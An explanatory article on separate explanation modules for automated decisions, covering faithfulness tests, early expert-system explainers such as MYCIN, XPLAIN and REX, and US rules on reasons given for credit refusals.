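# Separate explanation modules for automated decisions, and whether people can understand what they produce

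## What an explanation module is and what is asked of it

An explanation module is a computer program that gives reasons for another program's decisions. Lenders, hospitals and public authorities leave many decisions, or a first draft of them, to automated systems that take in data about a case and return a result, such as a credit score, a fraud alert or a likely diagnosis. Often the result comes without reasons. The system may be too complicated for anyone to follow, or its owner may keep its workings secret. An explanation module supplies the missing reasons from outside, without changing the system.

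A woman applies to a bank for a loan. A program reads her income, number of open debts and years in her present job, and returns a refusal. This program is the *decision system*, and each item it reads is a *feature*. A second program, the explanation module, produces a sentence for the refusal letter: "The main factor was your income." The applicant is the *reader*. The sentence may also go to an analyst who reviews refusals, an auditor who looks for discrimination or a developer who suspects a fault, and these people want different things from it.

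Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, use the example of a bank refusing an applicant to distinguish explanations from mere reasons. They argue that telling the applicant the algorithm returned a "no" gives her a reason, but no more insight than "Because I said so" gives a child who wants more candy. On their account, a reason becomes an explanation when it bears on the purpose of the question, lets the asker act in a more informed way, and is at least roughly true. It follows that no single explanation works for everybody. An answer about wavelengths of light explains to a physics class why a car is red, but not to someone who has no concept of a wavelength.

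### Attached modules, interpretable models and self-explanation

A bank that wants reasons for its refusals can choose from three designs, one of which is to keep an opaque decision system and attach an explanation module to it. Besold and Uckelman trace a version of this idea to the 1990s, when researchers proposed dividing a reasoning program into one component that solves the problem and another that communicates the result. With machine learning, the module can itself be a learning system that treats the decision system as a black box. A 2018 survey of the field in Communications of the ACM lists this strategy, along with the worry that the explanation may not accurately describe the original system.

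The bank can instead use an *interpretable model*, a decision system simple enough to read directly, such as a short list of if-then rules, which needs no explanation module. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that high-stakes decisions call for such a model because its explanation is what it actually computes. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, caution that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" has to be verified. For example, researchers had treated the attention weights of language-processing networks as a built-in explanation until later work cast doubt on this.

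If the decision system is a language model, a program that produces text, the bank can also ask it to explain its own decisions. There is some evidence that these self-explanations contain information that outsiders lack. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) found that a model's own explanations helped observers predict its behaviour better than explanations from other models did, even when the other models were stronger. However, *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that asking for an explanation may influence the decision itself, and that the same model can give different answers, with different explanations, to the same input. A module that runs after the decision avoids the first problem.

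### The 2017 proposal

In *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) based a regulatory proposal on the attached module. Their working group of legal scholars, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, convened by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, wrote soon after a debate over whether the European Union's new data protection law contained a right to explanation. They argued that an AI system should be able to explain a decision wherever the law would require a human to explain it, so that nobody could use a machine to avoid accountability. For now, they thought, the law should hold AI systems to no higher standard than people.

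Much depends on what they meant by an explanation: a description, in terms a person can follow, of how a decision-maker got from a particular set of inputs to a particular conclusion. This is less than full transparency. Courts do not ask a loan officer for a record of the signals in her neurons, and on this view they need not ask a program for its flow of bits. What the law usually wants to know is whether certain factors affected the outcome, and how. An explanation should therefore answer at least one of these questions:

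- **What were the main factors in the decision?** Society often prescribes them. A custody ruling must take account of the child's interests, and a criminal prosecution must leave race out.
- **Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision?** This matters most when a piece of information has both proper and improper uses, so that its mere presence proves nothing.
- **Why did two similar cases get different decisions, or two different cases the same one?** A bank may rely on income. It should not rely on it heavily for one applicant and lightly for her near-twin.

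These questions all concern particular decisions, so they call for a *local explanation*, an account of one decision rather than of the system's overall behaviour. One loan application may be rejected because of payment history and the next because of income. To find out which factor mattered, a tester can use *perturbation*, which means making a small change to the input, running the system again and checking whether the output changes. This method suits computer programs because a tester can rerun them as often as needed under identical conditions, which is impossible with a loan officer.

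### The agreement test

In the formal version of the proposal, the decision system takes an input x and returns a prediction ŷ. Its designer wants ŷ to match the true outcome y, such as whether the borrower repays. The explanation module must output a readable rule, e_x, which takes the same input x and returns a prediction ỹ. Its designer wants ỹ to match ŷ whether or not ŷ is correct, so a good module attached to a bad credit model will reproduce the model's mistakes.

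*Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation matches how the decision system actually behaves or computes. In the 2017 framework, the rule e_x is locally faithful if ỹ and ŷ agree at x and under small perturbations of x. Doshi-Velez and colleagues also call this property counterfactual, because an applicant who learns that she was refused a loan because of her income may reasonably expect one once her income rises. They expect the rule to hold only for related cases, so an explanation of a frail, elderly patient's treatment need not apply to a young patient.

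The property is easy to turn into a score:

local faithfulness = (perturbed inputs on which ỹ = ŷ) ÷ (all perturbed inputs tested)

Suppose the applicant earns €28,000, has four open debts and has been in her job for two years, and suppose the module's rule is "refuse if income is below €30,000, otherwise approve". A tester generates 1,000 variants of her application and runs each one through both programs. Four of them might look like this:

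| Income | Open debts | Years in job | Decision system (ŷ) | Module's rule (ỹ) | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €27,000 | 4 | 2 | refuse | refuse | yes |
| €28,000 | 3 | 2 | refuse | refuse | yes |
| €31,000 | 4 | 2 | approve | approve | yes |
| €31,000 | 6 | 2 | refuse | approve | no |

If the two programs agree on 930 of the 1,000 variants, the rule is 93% faithful in this neighbourhood. The tester also has a list of the 70 variants on which they disagree. If all 70 combine an income above €30,000 with six or more debts, the rule lacks a condition about debts, which the module's designer can add. The paper suggests that regulators could also use this measure. A law could require a system to be explainable some proportion of the time, or in certain kinds of case, which would allow more complex logic in the few cases that need it.

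A score of 93% means little unless we know how the outcomes are split in the neighbourhood. If the decision system refuses 880 of the 1,000 variants, a rule that always refuses would already score 88%. The size of the neighbourhood matters as well. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) defines a similar measure, the *local loss*, as the share of real cases in the region around x on which the explanation and the system disagree. If the region contains only the applicant, the loss is zero, but the explanation only repeats the decision. If it covers the whole population, the simple rule has to replace the system it was meant to explain.

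Rudin raises a harder objection. An explanation that agrees with the system 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and a person who cannot tell which part she is looking at has no reason to trust either program. The 2017 answer, that the failures are identifiable, holds for a tester who can query the decision system at will, but not for an applicant who has only her own letter, and probably not for a group of applicants who pool their letters. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg studied an auditor who sees only a sample of cases with their decisions and explanations. They proved that the number of cases the auditor needs grows roughly in inverse proportion to the share of the population in the smallest region an explanation covers. For one simple artificial population with d features, they show that a linear explanation at certain points either is wrong for at least a sixth of the neighbouring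 cases or covers no more than 3^(1−d) of the population, which with 20 features is less than one case in a billion.

An explanation can also agree with the system for the wrong reasons. Rudin gives the example of a system that predicts rearrest from age and criminal record. Both correlate with race in the data she had seen, so an explanation that cites race could reproduce most of the system's outputs even though the system never uses race. The perturbation test does better here than a plain comparison of outputs, because changing only the race field flips the explanation's prediction but not the system's. However, the data must include race, and the tester must think to change it.

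### Trade secrets and a market for explainers

The agreement test needs only inputs and outputs, and Doshi-Velez and colleagues drew two conclusions from this. First, an examiner can test a system without the company disclosing how it works. If the legal question is whether race played an improper part in a loan decision, the examiner can change the race in the application and see whether the result changes. If it does, that settles the question, and the company may investigate the cause, such as bad training data or a bad algorithm, in private. Second, if the explanation system is distinct from the AI system, firms can specialise in building explanation systems.

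The claim about secrecy has held up only in part. A year later, *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2018) showed that one popular class of explanations, those that report how steeply the output changes with each input, quickly reveals the model itself. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) states that a completely faithful explanation discloses the reasoning actually used, but that a lender will not use a model that a rival can easily reverse-engineer from such disclosures. By contrast, *CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that, for two common explanation methods in their default settings, rankings of influential features gave someone trying to copy a model no systematic advantage over predictions alone. How much an explanation reveals about a model therefore depends on its type, and for some types the predictions reveal more than the explanation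 does.

A separate explanation industry raises the problem of who picks the explainer. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings, where a developer and a doctor both want a better diagnostic tool, from adversarial ones, where a bank has refused a loan and the customer wants to contest the refusal. There, the bank usually provides the explanation and has many to choose from. Bordt and colleagues applied four explanation programs to one person's case and one decision system. One program attributed a large share of the result to the first of twelve features, and another ranked the ninth feature highest. In a standard German credit dataset, they found more than 100 different *counterfactual explanations* for each individual, which are statements of what would have had to differ in the input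 for the decision to be different. A bank that can choose the explanation program can therefore, within limits, choose which explanation the customer receives, and each possible explanation may be accurate but incomplete.

They also argue that an examiner with enough access to test the explanations could usually test the decisions directly, which would make the explanations redundant. This seems right for a regulator who wants to know whether race affected the decisions. It is less convincing for the applicant, who has no such access and wants to know what to do next.

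### Difficulties the proposal named

Doshi-Velez and colleagues thought the kind of explanation they described was generally feasible but sometimes burdensome.

Raw inputs often mean nothing to a reader. A loan form has a field for income, but a camera produces pixel values, and a clinical system may take in tens of thousands of variables that a doctor would sum up in a word such as "sepsis". Before a module can explain a decision in terms such as gender or hypertension, somebody has to train it to map the raw input to those terms, usually on large amounts of data that contain both. Even then, the perturbation test is awkward. To show that a security system that reads faces does not discriminate by gender, a tester needs a second face that differs from the first only in gender.

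Deleting a sensitive term such as age or social class from the data does not remove its influence, because a decision system can reconstruct it from shopping patterns. The paper concludes that designers must measure whatever the law is meant to protect, and that the law must let them collect this information for that purpose and prohibit any other use.

All this assumes the designer knows in advance which terms will matter. In a lawsuit, the parties generally settle the relevant terms after the fact. A human witness can answer an unforeseen question, but a module needs new training data to refine its account. If a dataset never recorded age, no one can search it for proxies for age. The working group suggested fallbacks from existing legal practice. A court can draw inferences against the party that should have had the information, or the parties can agree on an acceptable proxy.

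Building systems that can explain their decisions also adds expense. People store the information needed to explain a decision as they make it, without anyone planning for this. A program keeps its inputs and intermediate steps only if it is designed to do so, and its designer may have good reasons, such as privacy, to delete them. The engineering burden is heaviest for small companies. A duty to explain everything might also push firms towards systems that are easy to explain but worse at the task. The authors remark that a toaster might never reach the shops if it had to explain how it determined that the bread was ready, whereas a slightly less accurate loan system may be worth having if outsiders can verify that it does not discriminate. They would ask for explanations under the same conditions in which people already owe them: the decision affects someone else, there is some value in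 knowing whether it was wrong, and there is some reason to suspect that it was. They admit that they had little data on the actual costs.

### Faithful to the system, usable by the reader

The formal framework requires the rule e_x to be human-interpretable, but the agreement test does not check this. Suppose the bank's module replaces its one-line rule with one that has sixty conditions on twenty-five features and agrees with the decision system on 998 of the 1,000 variants. The new rule is almost entirely faithful, but the applicant cannot tell from it what to change. An explanation can also be easy to understand but unfaithful to the system. Suppose the letter tells her that her income was too low, when the system refused her because of her debts. She takes on more hours, applies again with €32,000 a year and is refused again.

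Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish faithfulness from *plausibility*, meaning how convincing an explanation is to people, and they insist on evaluating the two separately. They argue that people should not judge faithfulness at all, because anyone who understood the system well enough to do so would not need the explanation. They also argue that an explanation can improve people's performance without being faithful. They imagine a module that highlights words in a text, supposedly to show what the system relied on. It highlights random meaningful words when the system is right and random punctuation marks when the system is wrong. Users soon learn to distrust the cases with highlighted punctuation and make better decisions, even though the highlights don't show what the system relied on.

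*Simulatability*, a common measure that falls between the two tests, is how well a reader can predict the decision system's output after seeing an explanation. When the reader is a person, a poor result could mean that the explanation is false or that the person did not follow it, so some researchers test explanations without a person. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) rebuild a predictor mechanically from the explanation and compare it with the decision system on new cases. They say this measures whether an explanation is informative, not whether anyone can understand it. In the same experiments, some established scores that reward simple explanations ranked a deliberately damaged explanation above the intact one.

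Mayne and colleagues used language models as the readers. Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that an explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If a reader correctly predicts 80% of a system's answers unaided and 85% with the explanation, the gain is 5 points out of a possible 20, or 25%. For the self-explanations of 18 language models, tested on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. The explanations therefore helped readers predict the models' answers but left most of the readers' errors uncorrected. Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five readers to the wrong prediction. In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car run into four men and steering it into four women. It let the car hit the men, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men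 and women were swapped, it steered the car into the men.

Measures of faithfulness also disagree. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit an input so that their own answer would change, and found that the success rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size, but Mayne and colleagues found no clear trend with size among commercial models. Since nobody can observe the decision process directly, every test uses a proxy, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation problem.

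The main danger for readers is *overreliance*, which means accepting a system's output when it is wrong. Doshi-Velez and colleagues cite drivers who had accidents because they followed incorrect GPS directions. A convincing explanation can make overreliance worse. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) gives a clinical example in which a doctor accepts an unfaithful explanation without checking it and the patient gets the wrong treatment. Readers may also ignore explanations. Communications of the ACM observed that people may give the notices that regulation might require no more attention than they give the fine print of a software licence.

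## MYCIN and the first explanation programs

MYCIN was a program that advised physicians on bacterial infections. Researchers at Stanford University built it in the 1970s as one of the first *expert systems*, programs that store a specialist's knowledge as rules and apply them to a case. A physician answered its questions about a patient and any laboratory cultures, and MYCIN then listed the organisms probably responsible and recommended drugs.

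MYCIN's builders planned for explanations from the start. According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), researchers on medical expert systems recognised that physicians would ignore advice without a rationale. MYCIN therefore had an Explanation Program, which *The Structure of the MYCIN System* shows as separate from the program that ran the consultation. The Explanation Program had an unusual advantage for an explanation module, because it could read the decision system's rules and a full record of how the system had used them.

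### How MYCIN reached a conclusion

Roughly paraphrased, MYCIN's rule 37 has four conditions: the organism is gram-negative (the result of a standard staining test), it is rod-shaped, it can grow with or without oxygen, and the patient did not catch the infection in hospital. If all four hold, there is strong evidence, 0.8, that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes many gut bacteria. The 0.8 is a *certainty factor*, a measure of how strongly one should believe the conclusion if the conditions definitely hold.

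MYCIN worked backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it collected the rules that drew conclusions about identity and tried them in turn. Rule 3 depended on the organism's category, so finding the category became a new goal, and MYCIN tried the rules for that, including Rule 37. Rule 37 depended on where the patient caught the infection, which no rule could determine, so MYCIN prompted the physician for the answer.

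The program stored all this in a *history tree*. Each point in the tree was a goal. Under it, MYCIN recorded the question it asked or the rules it tried and, for each rule, whether it succeeded or why it failed.

### WHY and HOW

During a consultation, a physician could respond to any question from MYCIN with the command WHY. The module interpreted this as a request for the rule that needed the information and what that rule was meant to establish, which it found by moving one step up the history tree. For the command HOW, it moved down the tree to the rules or answers that a finding was based on.

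Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, print a consultation in which MYCIN's fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. Before answering, the physician gives four commands:

| Command | Where the module looks | Content of the reply |
|---|---|---|
| WHY | Up to Rule 37 | The answer will help to determine the organism's category. The stain, shape and oxygen conditions already hold, so only the hospital question remains. |
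| WHY (repeated) | Up again to Rule 3 | The category will help to determine the organism's identity. |
| HOW (the oxygen finding) | Down to Rule 27 | Rule 27 gave 0.8 for growth with or without oxygen and 0.2 for growth only without it. |
| HOW (the stain result) | Down to question 11 | The physician supplied this result. |

Every rule was built from a library of about 60 standard parts, each with a fill-in-the-blank English template, so nobody had to write these replies in advance. When a specialist added a rule made of these parts, the module could translate it at once. After the consultation, the physician could also type questions in ordinary English, which the module interpreted using a dictionary of about 1,400 words and about 50 sentence patterns. If a physician asked why MYCIN had ruled out streptococcus, the module looked up the rules that would have identified the organism as streptococcus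 and reported what had blocked them.

Such an explanation is almost guaranteed to be faithful, since the rule on the screen is the rule the program ran. The exception is the program that decides which rule to try next. Scott and colleagues wrote their own knowledge of how that program worked into the module instead of having the module read its code, so anyone who changed that program would have had to change the module to match.

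### What the trace left out

William Clancey, one of the module's developers, discovered its shortcomings when he built GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to tutor medical students. He was surprised by how little the explanations could help them. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, he concluded that the module could only report a *trace*, the steps the program took. The rules did not contain their *justification*, the medical reason for believing them, or the *strategy*, the reason for taking the steps in that order, so the module could not explain either.

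His example of a missing justification is a rule against prescribing tetracycline, an antibiotic, to children under eight. The drug binds to growing bone and permanently blackens the teeth. The rule mentions only the child's age and the drug, so a physician who has only the trace cannot see when to break it. Knowing about the teeth would let the physician see that discolouration matters less than an infection that may kill the child.

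Strategy missing from an explanation is harder to notice. Under one rule, certain bacteria may be responsible if the infection is meningitis, there is only circumstantial evidence about the organism, the meningitis is bacterial, the patient is over 17 and the patient is an alcoholic. Only the alcoholism is real evidence for those bacteria. The age condition spares the physician a pointless question, because the rule's writers assumed that children are not alcoholics. The first three conditions set the context, and their order makes MYCIN establish meningitis before it checks which kind. All five conditions appear in the same format, so a reader of the trace could easily conclude that being over 17 is evidence for particular bacteria.

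Sometimes MYCIN had no strategy to report. It tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which was the order people had entered them in. If it asked about alcoholism before steroids, that was because the alcoholism rule was number 535 and the steroid rule was number 543, which would be a true explanation but no use to a medical student.

Clancey found that physicians often could not say why a rule they followed was correct, or could do so only slowly and tentatively. The intermediate steps stay the same from patient to patient, so experts do not need to go through them each time, and leaving them out of the rules was not careless. It is also unclear how many steps to restore. A full account of the tetracycline rule soon reaches the theory of chemical bonds, but most people are satisfied once they learn of the drug's effect on teeth. Clancey thought an explanation satisfies when it connects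 to something the reader already understands.

An explanation can help people remember a rule even if it isn't true. Medical students remembered that low glucose in the spinal fluid suggests bacterial meningitis by picturing bacteria eating the glucose. Biologists have since discredited this account, but Clancey still considered it a useful aid to memory.

### NEOMYCIN

Clancey and Reed Letsinger reorganised MYCIN's knowledge into a new system, NEOMYCIN, to make the strategy explicit. They arranged the diseases in a hierarchy and labelled the links to record, for example, which causes of bacterial meningitis are common and which are unusual. Separate *meta-rules* governed how the program searched the hierarchy. One directed it to pursue any unusual causes after the common ones. When the current hypothesis was bacterial meningitis, NEOMYCIN looked up the label "unusual causes", found three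 groups of bacteria, and investigated each in turn.

The meta-rule contains no medical knowledge, so a student can apply it to other diseases. It also determines which question NEOMYCIN asks next, so an explanation of the program's strategy is still a trace. Developing NEOMYCIN took many hours with the original rule authors to work out the purpose of each condition.

Clancey describes a small program that produced justifications for MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules on bacterial meningitis. It removed the conditions that only set the context or saved a question, and related the remaining conditions to the usual course of an infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to a site, multiplies and causes symptoms. For the alcoholism rule, it printed that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and leaves the patient more open to infection. This is far more informative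 than the trace, but MYCIN never used this information to reach a diagnosis. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) later called such justifications "post-hoc design rationales". They help people understand why someone wrote a rule and improve it, but they do not prove the rule correct.

### XPLAIN: recording the reasons while writing the program

William Swartout, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, looked for a way to tie justifications to the program. He worked with the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, which helped physicians adjust doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is dangerous in excess. In *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, he traced the difficulty to the way people write programs. A programmer needs to know why a high calcium level calls for less digitalis in order to write the instruction, but the computer can carry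 out the instruction without that reason. The reason therefore never gets into the code, and translating the code into English cannot recover it.

His solution, XPLAIN, had a computer write the advisory program and keep its working. Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, gives the full account of the system, which has four main parts:

- **The domain model** holds facts about the subject. For example, raised calcium makes the heart more likely to produce beats of its own, digitalis has the same effect, and this can lead to a fatal disturbance of rhythm.
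- **The domain principles** are general methods with blanks. One of them covers any finding that adds to a dangerous effect of a drug: check for the finding, and lower the dose if it is present.
- **The automatic programmer** starts from a broad goal, such as administering digitalis, and breaks it into smaller ones. At each step it picks a principle that suits the goal, and fills the blanks from the domain model. The principle about dangerous effects, combined with the facts about calcium, yields an instruction to check calcium. The process ends when every step is something a computer can execute.
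- **The refinement structure** is the record of this process, a tree that runs from the broad goal down to the finished code.

When a physician asks why the program asks for a calcium level, the explanation module starts from that instruction and goes up the tree to the principle and facts that produced it. It can then answer that, to guard against digitalis poisoning, the program will lower the dose if calcium is high, because calcium and digitalis both make stray heartbeats more likely.

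This justification is more likely to be faithful than one added afterwards. The program does not use the fact about stray heartbeats when it calculates a dose, but that fact is the reason the instruction exists. If a developer deleted the fact and generated the program again, the calcium check should disappear. But the explanation cannot show that the fact is correct, and the method works only for programs built this way. A bank could not attach XPLAIN to a credit model it already owned, which the 2017 proposal for separate explanation systems would require.

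### REX: a separate route to the same conclusion

Michael Wick and William Thompson left the expert system unchanged and gave the explanation module its own knowledge. They introduced this approach in *Reconstructive Explanation* (1989) and developed it at length in *Reconstructive expert system explanation* (1992). In the later paper, they argue that existing explanations suited the engineers who maintained a system much better than the people who used it, because the explanations were little more than traces. An engineer looking for a faulty rule wants every step, but a user wants to know why the conclusion makes sense, and the order in which the program found it may be a poor way to explain that.

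Their system, REX, treats explanation as a second problem to solve. The expert system first reaches its conclusion in its usual way. REX then takes that conclusion and selected information from the expert system's work, searches a separate body of explanatory knowledge for a path from the evidence to the conclusion, and turns that path into text.

One example used for REX is a concrete dam under excessive load, with broken pipes in the foundation, slow drainage, high water pressure under the dam and movement downstream. An expert system may process these findings in any order that follows from its rules. REX arranges them as a story of cause and effect. Water eroded the soil under the dam, which broke the pipes, which slowed the drainage, which raised the pressure, which made the dam slide. An engineer can follow this at once and compare it with what she knows about dams.

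She learns less about the expert system. Suppose it had a bad rule that attributed every problem in dams over fifty years old to erosion. REX could still find the same chain of causes for this dam and print the same convincing explanation. She would have good reason to believe the erosion diagnosis, but that would give her no reason to trust the expert system on the next dam.

REX made this trade-off explicit and partly adjustable by letting a designer decide how closely its explanation must follow the expert system's reasoning. If REX must include every step, the result is close to a trace. If it receives only the evidence and the conclusion, it can look for the clearest argument, but that argument shows almost nothing about how the program reasoned. REX may still help check the answer, since a conclusion should be re-examined if REX can find no path that supports it.

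### What physicians asked for and what persuaded auditors

The early developers had some evidence that their intended readers wanted explanations. Teach and Shortliffe surveyed 146 physicians around 1980 for *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*. Of these, 85 had registered for a course on medical computing at Stanford. The other 61 were Stanford faculty and affiliated local physicians who answered a questionnaire mailed to a random sample of 149. The physicians rated 15 possible demands on a computer consultant from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important).

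The ability to explain its decisions ranked first, with an average of 1.42, followed by portability at 1.14. Simulating a physician's thought processes scored 0.64, and never making an incorrect diagnosis scored −0.45. Teach and Shortliffe concluded that physicians would reject a system that gave dogmatic advice, even if its diagnoses were very accurate.

That is a strong conclusion to draw from a questionnaire. The physicians were saying what a system should do, and someone who would forgive an occasional wrong diagnosis in principle may not do so in practice. More than half of the sample had chosen to take a course on the subject, and only 41% of those who received the questionnaire by post returned it. The item also did not distinguish a trace from a justification, so we cannot tell from the survey whether MYCIN's WHY would have satisfied the people who rated explanation so highly. Teach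 and Shortliffe recommended that a system justify its advice in terms that are "understandable and persuasive", which is a different aim from showing how the program works.

*The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice* (Ye and Johnson, 1995) compared three types of explanation: traces, justifications and explanations of strategy. Twenty practising auditors evaluated the output of a simulated expert system that performed auditing tasks. Explanations made the advice more acceptable to the auditors, and justifications changed their attitudes the most. This fits Clancey's account of what MYCIN lacked, although the sample was small.

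The experiment measured whether auditors came to believe the advice, which is good only if the advice is right. Ye and Johnson expected their findings to extend to other fields where decisions depend on judgement, have serious consequences and are difficult to verify. Overreliance would also be hardest to detect in those fields. Justification, the type of explanation that persuaded the auditors most, is the type that need not describe the program's reasoning at all.

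*An empirical investigation of the effect of variations in expert system explanation* also found that acceptance might depend on justifications. Subjects who received justifications also rated the system's ease of use differently, although the justifications did not affect it. Their answers may reflect a better general impression of the system more than a better understanding of its advice. The study also compared explanations that appeared automatically with ones that users had to request, and found that having to press a single key may influence whether a person looks at an explanation.

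## Reasons given to people refused credit in the United States

The United States began requiring lenders to explain credit refusals while MYCIN's developers were adding explanations to win physicians over. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) prohibits lenders from discriminating by race, sex, religion and several other characteristics. Amendments in 1976 required lenders to give specific reasons to anyone who suffers an *adverse action*, such as a refusal of credit, the closure of an account or a refusal to raise its limit. A lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If the decision is adverse, the lender must either state its reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them.

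The letter, known as an *adverse action notice*, is meant to discourage lenders from discriminating by making them explain their decisions. It is also meant to help applicants learn what to improve or discover that the lender had the wrong information. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) draws a different requirement from each purpose. To discourage discrimination, the notice must faithfully represent the reasons for the decision, since a lender could otherwise cite something innocuous when the real reason was race. To educate applicants, what they fairly infer from the notice must also be true. An applicant who reads "income" will suppose that hers was too low and that a higher one would help. If that is untrue, the notice misleads her even though the lender did use her income.

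### What Regulation B requires

The detailed rules are in Regulation B, which the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers. A lender may not simply tell the applicant that she failed to reach a qualifying score or meet its internal standards. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on the notices, also requires the reasons to describe accurately the factors the lender actually scored and to include every principal one, even one with no obvious connection to creditworthiness, such as the age of the applicant's car. If a single fact, such as a bankruptcy, triggers an automatic refusal, the lender must name that fact. If a program scores the application and a person then reviews it, the reasons must come from the stage that the applicant failed.

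The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons, but states that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The lender also doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, the notice may list "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

A lender can lawfully give just the name of a feature as the reason for a refusal. Lenders usually draw these names from a fixed list of *reason codes*, each with a stock phrase. The explanation module is a program that selects a few codes and prints their phrases. The checklist in Regulation B's sample forms includes "length of employment" and "limited credit experience", according to *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023).

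*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) points out that neither the statutes nor the regulation defines a "principal" reason well. The commentary does describe two acceptable ways of choosing reasons, but they can lead to different reasons for the same decision.

### One refusal, two main reasons

Suppose a lender uses a *scorecard*, a table of the points given for each feature of an applicant. Applicants need a total of at least 145 points to pass. One applicant scores 60 points for payment history, 30 for her use of available credit and 20 for the length of her credit history. Her total is 110, so the lender refuses her.

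The lender can choose the reasons by comparing the applicant's points on each feature with the average, either for applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark or for all applicants. The main reason is the feature on which the applicant falls furthest below that average.

| Feature | Her points | Average, just-passing applicants | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
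| Payment history | 60 | 75 | 15 | 90 | **30** |
| Use of available credit | 30 | 50 | **20** | 55 | 25 |
| Length of history | 20 | 25 | 5 | 40 | 20 |
| Total | 110 | 150 | 40 | 185 | 75 |

If the lender compares the refused applicant with applicants who barely passed, her main problem is her use of available credit, but if it compares her with all applicants, her main problem is her payment history. The commentary allows the lender to give either reason, even though the applicant, the scorecard and the decision are the same.

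Both answers are faithful because the scorecard only adds points, so the shortfalls account exactly for the gap between her total and the comparison group's average total. The comparison with people who barely got credit is probably closer to what a refused applicant wants to know than the comparison with the average applicant, who in this example passes easily. With only three features, the lender could list them all, and the choice of comparison group would change only their order. If the lender scored twenty features and listed four, that choice could determine which reasons the applicant saw.

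Neither letter gives her a workable plan. She needs 35 more points. The lender would still refuse her if she raised her points for credit use to the just-passing average, for a total of 130, or her points for payment history to the average for all applicants, for a total of 140. She would have to improve on two features, or on one by much more than the letters imply, and she can lengthen her credit history only by waiting. She could work this out from the scorecard, but the lender does not have to show it to her.

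The commentary also allows any other method whose results are substantially similar to those of either comparison. Lenders therefore have considerable freedom, because the two comparisons can produce different main reasons.

### When machine learning replaces the scorecard

Both comparisons require each feature to have its own points. In a neural network, or a model that combines hundreds of decision trees, the effect of one feature can depend on the values of the others.

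Suppose a model deducts 40 points from applicants who have both a recent missed payment and a nearly exhausted credit limit, but nothing from applicants who have only one of these problems. It also deducts 25 points for a short credit history. An applicant with all three problems loses 65 points. The lender could measure the effect of the missed payment by removing it and running the model again, which would raise her score by 40 points. Removing the nearly exhausted limit instead would also raise it by 40. Adding these effects to the 25 points for her short history gives a total of 105, although she lost only 65.

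Lenders can avoid this double counting with a *feature attribution*, a number for each feature's share of one output. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) adapts Shapley decomposition, also the basis of the explanation program SHAP, to refusal letters. In this example, the method would split the 40 points equally between the missed payment and the exhausted limit, giving each 20, and assign 25 to the short history. The total is now correct, but the short history has become the main reason, even though the applicant would gain more by fixing either of the other problems.

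The comparison group still matters too. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) cites a study of how the choice of group affects the reasons from models built from decision trees.

Machine learning also makes it easier to use data that applicants would not connect with credit. *An Introduction to Artificial Intelligence* (2019) discusses a model that considers whether a person's name appears in her email address, which might be related to whether she has a job. A refused applicant who reads "your name was not part of your email address" has the true reason, but she is unlikely to guess that the underlying problem was her employment. She might even get the loan by opening a new email account, although she would be no better able to repay it. By contrast, an applicant who learns that repeated overdrafts counted against her can see the connection and try to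 avoid them.

### The CFPB's circulars and their withdrawal

In its circular *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), the CFPB concluded that lenders must give applicants specific and accurate reasons for a refusal even when their algorithms make those reasons difficult or impossible to identify. Lenders may not use an algorithm that prevents them from giving such reasons, and they cannot use their failure to understand their own model as a defence.

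A footnote describes the output of explanation modules as an approximation of the model and requires lenders to be able to validate its accuracy, which "may not be possible with less interpretable models". A lender could do part of this validation with the agreement test from the 2017 proposal, but could not use it to choose between reporting the 20-point shares and the 40-point effects in the example above, because both describe the model correctly.

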